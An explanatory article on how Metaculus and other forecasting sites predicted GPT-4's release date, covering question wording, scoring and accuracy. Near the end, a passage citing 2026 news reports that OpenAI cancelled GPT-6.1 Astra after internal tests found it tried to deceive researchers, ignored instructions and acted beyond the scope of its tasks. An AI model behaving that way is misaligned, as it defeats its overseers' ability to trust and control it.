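# The Metaculus forecast of GPT-4's release date

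## What did the Metaculus question on GPT-4's release ask?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The American company OpenAI built it as the fourth in a numbered series. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network. The first GPT came out in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so anyone extending that yearly pattern would have expected GPT-4 in 2021. OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023. Until then, people had to guess the date, and some did so on forecasting sites, where they expressed their guesses as probabilities.

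The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, and Max Wainwright founded Metaculus, one of these sites, in 2015. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose which proposals to publish and help edit them. Volunteers then enter forecasts, revise them as often as they like until the question closes, and receive scores once the site settles the outcome. Metaculus collects probabilities directly from its users and combines them. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, which uses real money, and Manifold, which uses play money, people instead buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a probability.

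### How a date question works

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a single number, but for a question that begins "When will..." they have to spread 100% of the probability over the possible dates. On Metaculus, they do this by dragging a slider to shift and stretch a bell curve along a calendar. A wider curve expresses more uncertainty. Someone who thinks a product will come out either at a spring conference or not until autumn can add a second bell curve and weight each one.

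A forecast can appear on screen as a probability density, which is the curve the user has just drawn, or as a cumulative probability, which makes dates easier to read off. The cumulative probability F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by date t. It starts near zero and rises over time. The median is the date when F(t) reaches 50%, and the middle half of the forecast runs from the date when F(t) is 25% to the date when it is 75%.

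Metaculus combines its users' forecast curves into one, which it calls the community prediction. This is roughly a median weighted by recency, so a forecast from last week counts for more than one from last year. Metaculus designed it to respond to broad shifts in opinion but stay fairly steady when a few people enter extreme forecasts. The site also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones.

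Suppose three people forecast the release of some imaginary product, all on the same day, so that recency makes no difference.

| Forecaster | By 30 June 2022 | By 31 December 2022 | By 30 June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 35% | 70% | 85% |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cleo | 15% | 30% | 65% |
| Combined | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The combined median date is 31 December 2022, and the middle half runs from 30 June 2022 to 30 June 2023. If the company ships the product on 1 May 2023, the median is four months too early, but the outcome still falls inside the middle half. This is an ordinary result, and even with a good forecast the outcome should fall outside the middle half about half the time. The median date means that Ana, Ben and Cleo together gave even odds that the product would be out by then, not that they expected it to come out on that day.

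A quarter of the combined probability lies after 30 June 2023, and the table doesn't show how it is spread over later dates. On the real site, this depends on the range of dates that the question allows. If the upper end is closed, forecasters have to put all their probability inside the range. If it is open, they can assign some to "later than the last date", which covers both a very late release and no release at all. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the upper limit of its range, because the booster had not flown by then.

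Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), for example, opened the day after GPT-4 came out and eventually drew 996 forecasters. At one point its community prediction had a median of 5 July 2025, with the middle half of the probability between 1 May and 30 September 2025 and 4.3% beyond the upper limit of 15 May 2026. Quoting only the median would omit the five-month spread around it.

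Every question also has resolution criteria, the written rules that the site's administrators use to settle it. Metaculus describes these as "akin to a legal contract" between the site and the forecasters. If the background text conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. A date question resolves to the time at which events satisfied the criteria, even if the administrators settle it later. When the criteria identify a day but no hour, the site uses noon in Coordinated Universal Time. A question's resolution therefore depends heavily on the wording of its criteria, and most of that wording is lost for the GPT-4 question.

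### The GPT-4 questions on record

The main date question was about when OpenAI would publicly release GPT-4, and the launch on 14 March 2023 settled it. The question's page appears to be missing from the public record. The surviving information, including that the question was about a public release, comes from people who mentioned it and quoted its forecast on a particular day. There is no first-hand record of its exact wording, author, opening date, allowed range of dates or number of participants. Nobody can now check whether a release to a waiting list would have counted.

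Two other Metaculus questions about GPT-4 have left pages behind. Neither can stand in for the missing one.

Matthew Barnett (2021), in *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?*, asked forecasters to predict GPT-4's announcement date on the condition that the model was created. The question opened on 18 June 2021, closed to new forecasts on 1 September 2021 and drew 37 forecasters. In an ordinary "when" question with an open upper end, forecasters who suspect that OpenAI might drop the project or give the next model another name should move probability past the last date. Barnett's condition excludes those cases, so forecasters only had to spread probability over the futures in which there is a GPT-4 to announce. Someone who seriously doubted that GPT-4 would ever exist could therefore consistently give an early median date for Barnett's question and a much later one for a plain "when"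 question.

Forecasters had 75 days to answer the question, which closed more than eighteen months before GPT-4's launch. The community median still shown on the page, 21 August 2022, therefore reflects what a small group thought in the summer of 2021, before any of the news that later changed opinion.

Barnett's question resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2023, about ten weeks before OpenAI announced the model. No reason is on record, and the label doesn't show whether the problem lay in the facts or in how the question was written. Metaculus now uses "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports conflict, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question was badly specified or rested on an assumption that failed. Until "annulled" became available in April 2023, "ambiguous" covered both cases. The practical effect is the same either way, since the site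 doesn't score ambiguous questions.

Metaculus' yes-or-no question *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* drew 151 forecasters, about four times as many as Barnett's question, and resolved yes. Its community prediction finished at 99.9%, the highest probability the site allows. The surviving copy has no author, dates or criteria, so what its writer meant by "release" is unknown.

A yes-or-no question of this kind gives less information about timing than a date question. A launch on 2 January and one on 30 December would both have made the answer yes, so a forecaster could get it right with no idea of the month. The chance of a release in 2023 can be calculated from a date question's curve, as F at the end of 2023 minus F at the end of 2022. In the invented example above, the chance of a release in the first half of 2023 is 75% minus 50%, or 25%. But a median date can't be calculated from a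 single probability for 2023. The subtraction answers the yes-or-no question only if both questions define the event in the same way, and we can't confirm from the record that the GPT-4 questions did.

### "Announced", "released" and "publicly available"

OpenAI announced GPT-4 and opened it to paying customers on the same day, 14 March 2023. Forecasters in 2021 or 2022 could not have known that the two events would coincide, and a careful one would have forecast a different date for each.

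An announcement requires only a statement from the company. *When will OpenAI announce o4?*, a later Manifold market about one of OpenAI's reasoning models, required an official announcement with information about the model's capabilities, but not public access. It added that under the same rule the preceding model, o3, would have counted as announced before January 2025. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, so anyone who had used a forecast of the announcement to plan for the release would have been months early.

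Companies seldom release a model before announcing it, so the chance that a company has announced a model by a given date should usually be at least as high as the chance that it has released it. GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because members of the public used it for some weeks before OpenAI announced it. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a post by a Manifold employee, noted after the launch that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4 in February 2023.

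Whether a model counts as "released" depends on who has access to it. The fullest surviving definition for GPT-4 comes from a Polymarket contract on whether the model would be out by 31 May 2023. The text is preserved on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading data. For the market to pay out on "yes", OpenAI had to make GPT-4 available as a "generally available public release" by 11:59:59 p.m. US Eastern Time that day. Open beta and open test versions counted, but closed betas and other non-public releases did not.

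Polymarket also had to define GPT-4, since OpenAI might have changed the name. The product had to be named GPT-4 or succeed GPT-3 as GPT-3 had succeeded GPT-2, and OpenAI could not have branded it as GPT-3.5 or a version of GPT-3. Polymarket would rely mainly on OpenAI's website, with a consensus of credible reporting as an alternative.

The wording is careful and covers most of what might have gone wrong: a private trial, an interim model with a half-step number, or a rumour that OpenAI never confirmed. But whether a model is a "successor in the way that GPT-3 was to GPT-2" is a matter of judgement, and people could have argued about it if they had learned in February what Bing was running on. The rule also doesn't mention price or waiting lists, and both complicated the actual launch. Wikipedia's article *GPT-4* described the model in the spring of 2023 as publicly available "in a limited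 form". People could use it through ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, but software developers who wanted to build on it had to join a waiting list.

The paid version seems to meet Polymarket's wording, because anyone willing to subscribe could use it. Traders do not seem to have worried about this, since the last recorded trades priced "yes" at 99 cents on the dollar. The answer would have been much less clear if OpenAI had opened only the waiting list. A waiting list could count as a public release, because anyone can sign up, or as a closed test, because the company decides who gets in and when.

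Forecasting questions about other products differed on whether access through a waiting list counted as public release. *When will OpenAI release GPT-4.5?*, a Manifold market from two years later, counted it as long as a portion of the general public had got through the list. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Microsoft's AI-powered “new Bing” be available to the public*, which opened on 23 February 2023, implied the opposite. Microsoft had announced the new Bing on 7 February and was gradually admitting people from a waiting list of several million, so the question makes sense only if that kind of access doesn't count as being available to the public. A forecaster who applied one site's definition to the other site's question could have predicted Microsoft's and OpenAI's actions correctly and still lost points.

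By the time of GPT-5, question writers had begun to separate these cases. Metaculus asked about general availability separately from the announcement. The Manifold market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* counted release through a reasonably priced subscription, but not limited previews.

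## How did the forecast move between 2020 and March 2023?

Two readings of the Metaculus forecast survive from the years before the launch. One is from summer 2021, on Barnett's question about GPT-4's announcement. The other is from February 2023, when a blogger quoted the site's odds of a release. Because the readings come from different questions, they can't be combined to show how the forecast moved. A Manifold employee also described how prices moved on that site in the last few months before the launch, giving the direction of each move but hardly any numbers.

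### Waiting for a successor to GPT-3

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, many observers expected the next model within about a year. No forecast from that time survives, so we can't tell how confident they were. In 2021 OpenAI instead released DALL-E, which generates images from text; CLIP, which matches images with descriptions; and Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code.

By the summer of 2021, Metaculus forecasters no longer expected GPT-4 to follow the yearly pattern of earlier GPT releases. Their median forecast on Barnett's question was 21 August 2022, more than two years after GPT-3. The question was conditional on GPT-4 being released, so doubts about whether it would ever exist can't explain the late date.

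In August 2021, while the question was open, Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, suggested a much longer wait. He told the magazine WIRED he had learned from a conversation with OpenAI that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters and would not appear for several years. Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion, so a wait of several years for a model more than 500 times as large sounded plausible. But the claim was second-hand, and Feldman had a commercial reason to talk about giant models because Cerebras had just unveiled a computer meant for training models of up to 120 trillion parameters.

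Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted the figure of 100 trillion parameters within weeks. JoshuaFox (2021), in *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*, had invited readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten to question Altman on 5 September 2021, and about 250 people came. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI* (2021), Altman confirmed that OpenAI was working on GPT-4. He said it would handle only text, accept longer passages than GPT-3 and probably not be much larger, though it would need far more computing power. He also said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for one with GPT-4.

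The Decoder took all this from one attendee's notes. No recording exists, Altman had the notes taken down, and another attendee complained that they misrepresented him. As reported, his remarks included no release date but gave reasons to expect both an earlier and a later release. If GPT-4 was going to be about the size of GPT-3, the main reason to expect a wait of several years no longer applied. But Altman also said that the team was concentrating on Codex and would use its available computing power there. Barnett's question had closed four days earlier, so its median can't show how forecasters reacted to his remarks.

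### ChatGPT and the rumours of early 2023

Barnett's median date passed without an announcement, and no Metaculus reading survives from 2022. OpenAI released several improved versions of GPT-3 that year. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on people's rankings of its answers, came in January. The GPT-3.5 models followed, and on 30 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on one of them. GPT-4 was further along than outsiders knew. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 launch statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), that it had spent six months refining the model's behaviour, so some version must have existed by about September 2022.

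ChatGPT's sudden popularity prompted speculation about what would come next. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *gpt-4 prediction*, reported that "word on the street" had GPT-4 coming out in early 2023, but added that people knew very little about it for certain. The Algorithmic Bridge (2022), a newsletter about AI, repeated the rumour of a 2023 release but warned readers that it might not come as soon as they expected. Neither named a source, whereas the false story about 100 trillion parameters had come from a named executive. The rumour of a 2023 release turned out to be right, but readers at the time had no good way to tell which of the two stories was true.

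In late 2022, Manifold's traders were optimistic about a quick release, but their optimism faded as the new year began, as a Manifold employee recounted in *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* A market with a fixed deadline tends to lose value simply because time passes, so the decline may not reflect bad news.

Suppose that on 1 December a trader gives a 10% chance to a release in December, 15% each to January, February, March and April, and 30% to anything later. If F is the trader's original cumulative probability, and the model has not come out by date t, the chance that it comes out by a deadline T is (F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). With these invented numbers, the forecast changes as follows:

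| Date, with no release so far | Chance of release by 28 February | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December | 40% | about 21 March |
| 1 January | 33% | end of March |
| 1 February | 20% | mid-April |

The trader has learned only that the model isn't out yet, but the chance of a release by the deadline has halved and the median has moved more than three weeks later. A falling price indicates bad news only if it falls faster than this, and the employee's description isn't detailed enough to tell whether Manifold's prices fell that fast.

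### Altman declines to give a date

In January 2023, Altman gave an interview in San Francisco at an event run by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* records that the interviewer asked whether GPT-4 would come out in the first quarter or the first half of the year. Altman replied that it would come out once OpenAI was confident it could release it safely and responsibly. He added that in general the company would release technology "much more slowly than people would like" and would hold it back for much longer.

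He also called the GPT-4 rumor mill "a ridiculous thing" (Fortune, 2023) and predicted that people would be disappointed because they were expecting something close to human-level general intelligence.

Altman's refusal to give a release date should have changed the forecast very little. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies their prior odds of a near release by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the release is near divided by its probability if the release is far off. An executive who doesn't want to reveal a launch date will give much the same non-answer in either case, so the ratio for the refusal is close to one. Altman's remark about moving slowly was a bit more informative, since it fits a late release better than an early one. Anyone who took it as a hint about GPT-4 would have moved their forecast in the wrong direction, because OpenAI launched the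 model about two months later.

No Metaculus reading from January survives, so we don't know whether forecasters took the hint.

### Bing's chatbot

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The press had reported rumours for about a week that it would run on GPT-4. The rumours were correct, but Microsoft described the model only as a next-generation OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, avoided saying whether it was GPT-4.

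Some people who studied the chatbot's answers thought that it reasoned better than ChatGPT and might well be GPT-4. Others thought the improvement was too small for GPT-4, or suspected that Microsoft was using a smaller version of it to save money. Manifold had a market on whether the chatbot was GPT-4, and *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* records that its price hovered at 50–60%.

The price of a GPT-4 release on Manifold spiked when the Bing chatbot came out. Traders may have bought because they thought Bing itself would count as the release, or because they took it as evidence that the model was finished and that OpenAI would soon offer it under its own name.

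The second reason was sounder, but it depended on Bing running on GPT-4. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trader gave a 60% chance of release by the end of March if it did, and 30% if it didn't. With a 55% chance that it did, the overall figure is 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 30%, or 46.5%. A plain confirmation from either company would have raised that to 60% at once, so their silence could hold the forecast down by 13.5 percentage points.

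Bing's chatbot clearly didn't meet Polymarket's rules, which required a general public release by OpenAI. In February, Microsoft was running the chatbot under its own brand, on a model it would not name, and admitting users from a waiting list. Metaculus's administrators evidently didn't count Bing either, since they resolved the main question based on GPT-4's launch in March.

Metaculus can backdate a resolution. If a looser question had asked only when members of the public could first use GPT-4, its administrators could have learned the answer in mid-March and resolved it to a day in February.

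Much would then have depended on how they treated the waiting list. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had a question on when the new Bing would become available to the public. Its staff at first kept the question open because Microsoft was still adding people gradually. They later judged that the waiting list had effectively ended, and pointed to 19 March, when Microsoft changed the main button on the sign-up page from "Join the Waitlist" to "Sign in to chat". By that standard, Bing became public five days after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

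Two days after that launch, Fortune (2023) suggested that Bing might be the best way to try GPT-4, since most people could get it from OpenAI only by paying $20 a month. Question writers seem to have remembered the confusion, because the rules of the later Manifold market on GPT-5, which appear in Mantic's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, exclude anything like GPT-4's preview through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

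### The Metaculus forecast in February 2023

Only one Metaculus forecast of GPT-4's release date is documented from before the launch. In February, Stephen McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023) reported that Metaculus gave a 50% chance of release by May 2023 and about a 93% chance by the end of the year. McAleese later wrote in a retrospective that the post came out just a month before the launch, so Bing's chatbot was probably already out.

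The figures are imprecise because "by May" could mean the start or end of the month, and McAleese didn't name the question they came from. The 50% fits the main date question, but the 93% could come from that question or from Metaculus's separate yes-or-no question about a release in 2023. If both come from the date question, forecasters gave about a 43% chance to a release between May and the end of December and 7% to anything later.

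Even on the earliest reading, the median was later than the rumours suggested. Some people who followed the talk on Twitter had been expecting GPT-4 in February. Metaculus's forecasters had access to the same talk and to Bing, but still gave no better than even odds of a release before May. Their caution about anonymous claims was reasonable, given how badly the 2021 story about GPT-4's size had held up. McAleese quoted Altman's January answer just before the Metaculus figures and similarly concluded that a release in 2023 was fairly safe to expect, but that the month was still quite uncertain.

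To predict the model's features, McAleese relied partly on Altman's remarks at the September 2021 meetup, including his statement that GPT-4 would handle only text. A reader objected that those remarks were too old to carry much weight. The reader was right, because the model OpenAI launched also accepted images. Altman may have described the plan accurately in 2021, but his remarks were nearly a year and a half old by early 2023.

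### The last five days

On Manifold, it remained very uncertain whether GPT-4 would be released before March. Traders made several large bets on "yes" during February, and the Manifold employee suspected that some came from people with inside information. GPT-4 had not been released when March began.

On 9 March, Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, told the audience at an AI event that GPT-4 was about to come out, reportedly the following week. Manifold's price then jumped.

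Braun's remark was much better evidence than anything before it. He spoke publicly and under his own name, for a company that worked closely with OpenAI and was already running the model. He named a date so close that everyone would soon know if he was wrong. A senior employee is very unlikely to do that when no launch is planned, so the likelihood ratio is large. If a forecaster had put the chance of a release by the end of March at 30%, the odds were 3 to 7. If Braun was 20 times as likely to make the remark with a launch planned as without one, the odds would rise to 60 to 7, or a probability of about 90%.

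However, Braun also reportedly said that GPT-4 would work with video, but the launch version accepted only text and images. He may have known the schedule better than the product, or he may have been describing features planned for later.

There is no record of how Metaculus's forecasters responded to Braun. The Polymarket contract drew 56 traders and about $118,000 in trading, but the late trades that Struct lists don't show the price before Braun spoke. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March, in the week he had named.

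## How accurate was the forecast?

The median forecast on Barnett's question in 2021 was 205 days too early. The median that McAleese quoted in February 2023 was 48 to 78 days too late. These medians come from different questions, so they don't show how much the forecast on either question improved.

### The errors in days

When Barnett's question closed on 1 September 2021, its median forecast was 21 August 2022, 354 days later. GPT-4 was released 559 days after the question closed, so the forecast was 205 days too early. The February 2023 median in *GPT-4 Predictions* was "May 2023", which was 48 to 78 days too late, depending on the day in May.

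The February forecast missed by fewer days than the 2021 forecast, but by more in proportion to the time left. If McAleese posted on 14 February, 28 days before the launch, the median forecast implied a wait of 76 to 106 days, roughly three to four times the actual wait. In 2021, forecasters had expected about 63% of the actual wait.

Both errors also depend on what counts as the release. Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before OpenAI launched it, while free ChatGPT users had to wait much longer. TNTOutburst (2023) posted the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI make the GPT-4 model available for free ChatGPT users?* the day after the launch, and it resolved to 16 May 2024.

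| What counts as the release | Date | 2021 median | February 2023 median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft launches the new Bing | 7 February 2023 | 170 days early | 83 to 113 days late |
| OpenAI launches GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 205 days early | 48 to 78 days late |
| Free ChatGPT users get GPT-4 | 16 May 2024 | 634 days early | 351 to 381 days early |

If free access counts as release, the February forecast was almost a year too early instead of too late. The Bing row is the least fair to the forecasters because Barnett asked about an announcement, and Microsoft didn't say in February which model it was using. McAleese's post also probably came out after 7 February, in which case the forecasters were predicting a future date for something that had already happened.

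### What the median leaves out

The distance between the median and the outcome doesn't show how sure the forecasters were. Someone who gave even odds of a release by May could have thought a March release quite likely or nearly impossible. The interquartile range would help distinguish these cases, but no record of it survives for either forecast.

The February 2023 forecast can be roughly reconstructed by assuming that McAleese's two figures came from the same question and that, from 14 February onwards, the daily chance of a release, given that GPT-4 wasn't out yet, stayed constant. If the chance that GPT-4 was still unreleased halved every 83 days, the median would be 8 May and the chance of a release by the end of the year would be 93%, which fits both figures. The chance of a release by 14 March would then be about 21%, and the middle 50% of the forecast would run from about 20 March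 to 30 July, so the launch would have fallen just before this range. On this curve the launch was only a mild surprise, though a curve of another shape would give somewhat different numbers.

Metaculus scores the whole curve through its height at the outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this formula for the baseline score of a date forecast at a single moment:

baseline score = 100 × (ln(pdf(outcome)) − ln(baseline)) / 2

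Here ln is the natural logarithm and pdf(outcome) is the height of the forecaster's probability density on the date the event happened, scaled so that a flat curve over the whole allowed range has a height of 1. The baseline is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are open. A flat forecast scores zero, and a negative score is worse than chance.

Suppose a question about a release in 2023 has both ends closed and twelve months of equal length. The narrow forecast puts 68% on May, 14% each on April and June, and 2% each on March and July. The wide forecast puts 14% on May, 13% each on April and June, 12% each on March and July, 10% each on February and August, and 8% each on January and September. Both have their median in the middle of May. A flat forecast would put one twelfth on each month and have a height of 1, so a curve's height in any month is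 its probability for that month times 12.

| Forecast | Height in March | Score if released in March | Height in May | Score if released in May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.24 | −71 | 8.16 | +105 |
| Wide | 1.44 | +18 | 1.68 | +26 |

If the release comes in mid-March, both medians miss by the same two months, but the scores differ by 89 points. The narrow forecaster bet heavily on May, which would have paid off well, and loses heavily when it goes wrong. (On the real site, Metaculus adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, which prevents extreme losses and barely changes these numbers.)

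The score doesn't depend on how close the rest of the curve was to the outcome. If the release is on 31 March, the narrow forecaster's 14% on April adds nothing to the score. Metaculus also considered "global" scores, which use the whole distribution and reward probability placed near the outcome.

The site's other main measure, the peer score, compares forecasters on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, where the log score is the logarithm of the probability or density a forecaster gave to the outcome.

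### A score of 17 for a forecast of 99.9%

Metaculus' yes-or-no question about a release in 2023 resolved yes. The community prediction was 99.9% at that point, but its baseline score was only 17.0. For this kind of question, the score at a single moment is 100 × (log₂(P) + 1), where P is the probability given to the correct answer, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and one of 99.9% scores 99.9.

The low figure comes from the way Metaculus averages scores over time. Every moment between a question's opening and its scheduled close counts equally. If the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero.

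Nobody can reproduce the score of 17.0 exactly, because the page's opening and closing dates are blank. The wording suggests that the question was one of 50 about the coming year in the *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), which Metaculus opened with the blogger Scott Alexander on 21 December 2022. If the question was due to stay open from then until the end of 2023, it would have run for 375 days, and GPT-4 came out on day 83. Even a perfect forecast from the first day would have scored 100 × 83/375, or about 22. If those dates are right, a score of 17.0 corresponds to a typical community prediction of about 85% while the question was open, which is respectable.

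Another GPT-4 question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI limit interactions with GPT-4 on ChatGPT due to model misbehavior* (2023), opened the day after the launch and ran until its scheduled close on 31 May rather than ending early. The community prediction finished at 1%, the answer was no, and the baseline score was 87.7.

Without the zeros, forecasters could gain by misreporting what they believe. A question about a release in 2023 can resolve yes at any time during the year but can resolve no only at the end. A forecaster could therefore enter 99% in January and their real estimate later. If the release came in January, the whole score would be based on the 99%, and if it didn't, those few weeks would hardly affect the score. Metaculus gives a similar example of an employee who might be fired after a performance review in the first week of the year. Without the zeros, the dishonest strategy earns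 68 points on average and the honest one 36. With the zeros, the dishonest strategy earns 48 and the honest one 56.

The score of 17.0 mostly reflects how soon OpenAI launched the model. It happens to match the median for all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, which was 17 as of November 2023. Metaculus switched to baseline and peer scores that month, so forecasters were still competing for points under an older system when GPT-4 came out.

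### Was GPT-4 early or late?

People who followed AI closely in early 2023 could reasonably say that GPT-4 arrived about on time. Its mid-March launch fits both the rumour in *gpt-4 prediction* and Metaculus's even odds of a release by May.

GPT-4 came out much later than people expected in 2020 or 2021. Earlier GPT models had been released about a year apart, which suggested a mid-2021 release, about 21 months too early. The median forecast on Barnett's question was closer, but still almost seven months too early.

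The two views are compatible because forecasters kept pushing their dates back as time passed without a release. The agreement in early 2023 is less impressive because the launch was only weeks away by then. The 205-day error matters much more to someone who, in 2021, wanted to plan a product around GPT-4.

In a launch video, OpenAI said that it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month as the 2021 median forecast. Nearly all of the error by Barnett's forecasters therefore corresponds to the time OpenAI spent testing and refining the model after training. The match between the median and the end of training may well be luck, since the question was about the announcement.

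### Metaculus's wider record on AI

The seven-month error in the 2021 forecast was in line with what was known about Metaculus's AI forecasts at the time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress sooner than it came.

That analysis also looked at 41 date questions, but only seven of them had resolved. Six of the seven had resolved before their median date, but this is weak evidence of the opposite bias, because when most questions have long horizons, the first to resolve are mostly those where the event came early. The analysis therefore also checked the forecasts for all 41 events. Forecasters had given five of them at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two had happened. Similarly, the typical probabilities on the yes-or-no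 questions implied that about 17 of 41 developments would occur by their deadlines, and 11 did.

Prieto studied a later set of 111 questions, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Their average log score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved questions on the site with a numerical or date range. A flat forecast scores zero, so the AI forecasts beat chance, but narrowly. About 70% of them scored above zero. Prieto suggested that the questions may have been harder than usual or may have attracted less careful forecasting, despite prize money.

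Prieto found that the forecasts had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasts looking about two years ahead were no less accurate than those looking less than a year ahead.

These results are only a loose guide to the GPT-4 forecast. Prieto's questions were about benchmarks, computing power, papers and economic indicators, with no category for release dates. Prieto also scored the Metaculus prediction, an aggregate that the site calculates with its own algorithm, instead of the community prediction. Both studies are also old. Most of Prieto's forecasts resolved before or shortly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, and neither study covers newer questions such as the one on GPT-5, where Metaculus' final median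 was a week too late.

Metaculus's weak results on AI don't seem to reflect a general lack of skill. In *Who Predicted 2023?*, Scott Alexander (2024) compared forecasts on 50 contest questions, which ranged from Bitcoin to the American presidential primaries. Metaculus ranked in the 99.5th percentile and Manifold in the 89th.

### What one question says about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if about half of all outcomes fall within the middle 50% of their forecast distributions. GPT-4's launch is a single outcome, so we can learn very little about calibration from it. Comparing it with two medians doesn't help much, because both are forecasts of the same event.

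Suppose a group is equally likely to be well calibrated or overconfident, and that the middle half of an overconfident group's forecast range would contain the outcome only 30% of the time. The outcome would then fall outside that range 50% of the time if the group is well calibrated and 70% of the time if it is overconfident. A miss is therefore 1.4 times as likely under overconfidence, so one miss raises the probability that the group is overconfident from 50% to only 58%. A single question can seriously discredit a forecast only if the forecast was extreme, for example if Metaculus had given a 0.1% chance of a release by mid-March. If the reconstruction above is roughly right, the actual figure was about one in five.

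The July 2021 analysis included 16 questions about numerical quantities. Only two of the outcomes fell inside the middle half of the forecast range, while about eight would be expected from a well-calibrated group. If the questions were independent, such a group would do that badly only about once in 480 tries. They weren't fully independent, since one swing in chip prices could throw off several forecasts at once, but overconfidence is still the most likely explanation.

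## Why are AI labs' release dates hard to predict, and have later forecasts done better?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and refining it. During that time, forecasters outside the company could not confirm that the model existed.

Suppose that this kind of testing takes between four and ten months. Someone at OpenAI who knew that training had ended in August 2022 would have expected a launch between December 2022 and June 2023. An outsider who thought that training might end at any time from August 2022 to August 2023 would have had to allow for a launch any time from December 2022 to June 2024. The outsider's range is 18 months, compared with six for the insider, even though both know the same amount about testing.

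Insiders have less of an advantage when forecasting further ahead. Outsiders later guessed that training GPT-4 took about six months, which would mean it began around February 2022. If so, training hadn't started when Barnett's question closed in September 2021, and OpenAI could only have guessed at a launch date. Knowing everything OpenAI knew would have helped forecasters a lot in February 2023 but only a little in 2021.

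OpenAI was more open about GPT-6. It launched the first model of that generation, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and wrote that its staff had started using the model weeks earlier. But the public knew about Astra by then, because OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it was slowing the release. According to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

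### Plans change

OpenAI used the delay for more safety tests. Fried (2026) explained in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it anyway, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, but restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

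OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

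A forecaster who had seen OpenAI's schedule in mid-September would have put most of their probability on an October release and been wrong. Forecasters also need to leave some probability beyond a question's last date in case the model is cancelled. The right amount depends on how often labs cancel models at the last stage, and labs have little reason to publish that.

Competition can also bring a launch forward. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in early December 2025 instead of late December because of its competitors, according to the background note to Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*. Since a planned date can move in either direction, a possible change is mainly a reason to widen the forecast, not to move its median.

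### Extrapolating from earlier models

Because outsiders know so little about a lab's plans, they may fall back on counting the months between its past models. The table shows the results of applying two simple rules to OpenAI's numbered GPT models. One rule assumes that the next gap will be as long as the last one, and the other assumes that it will equal the average of all the gaps so far.

| Model | Released | Months since previous model | Date predicted from last gap | Date predicted from average gap |
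| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | June 2018 | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 | – | – |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 16 | October 2019 (8 months early) | October 2019 (8 months early) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | October 2021 (17 months early) | June 2021 (21 months early) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | December 2025 (4 months late) | October 2024 (10 months early) |
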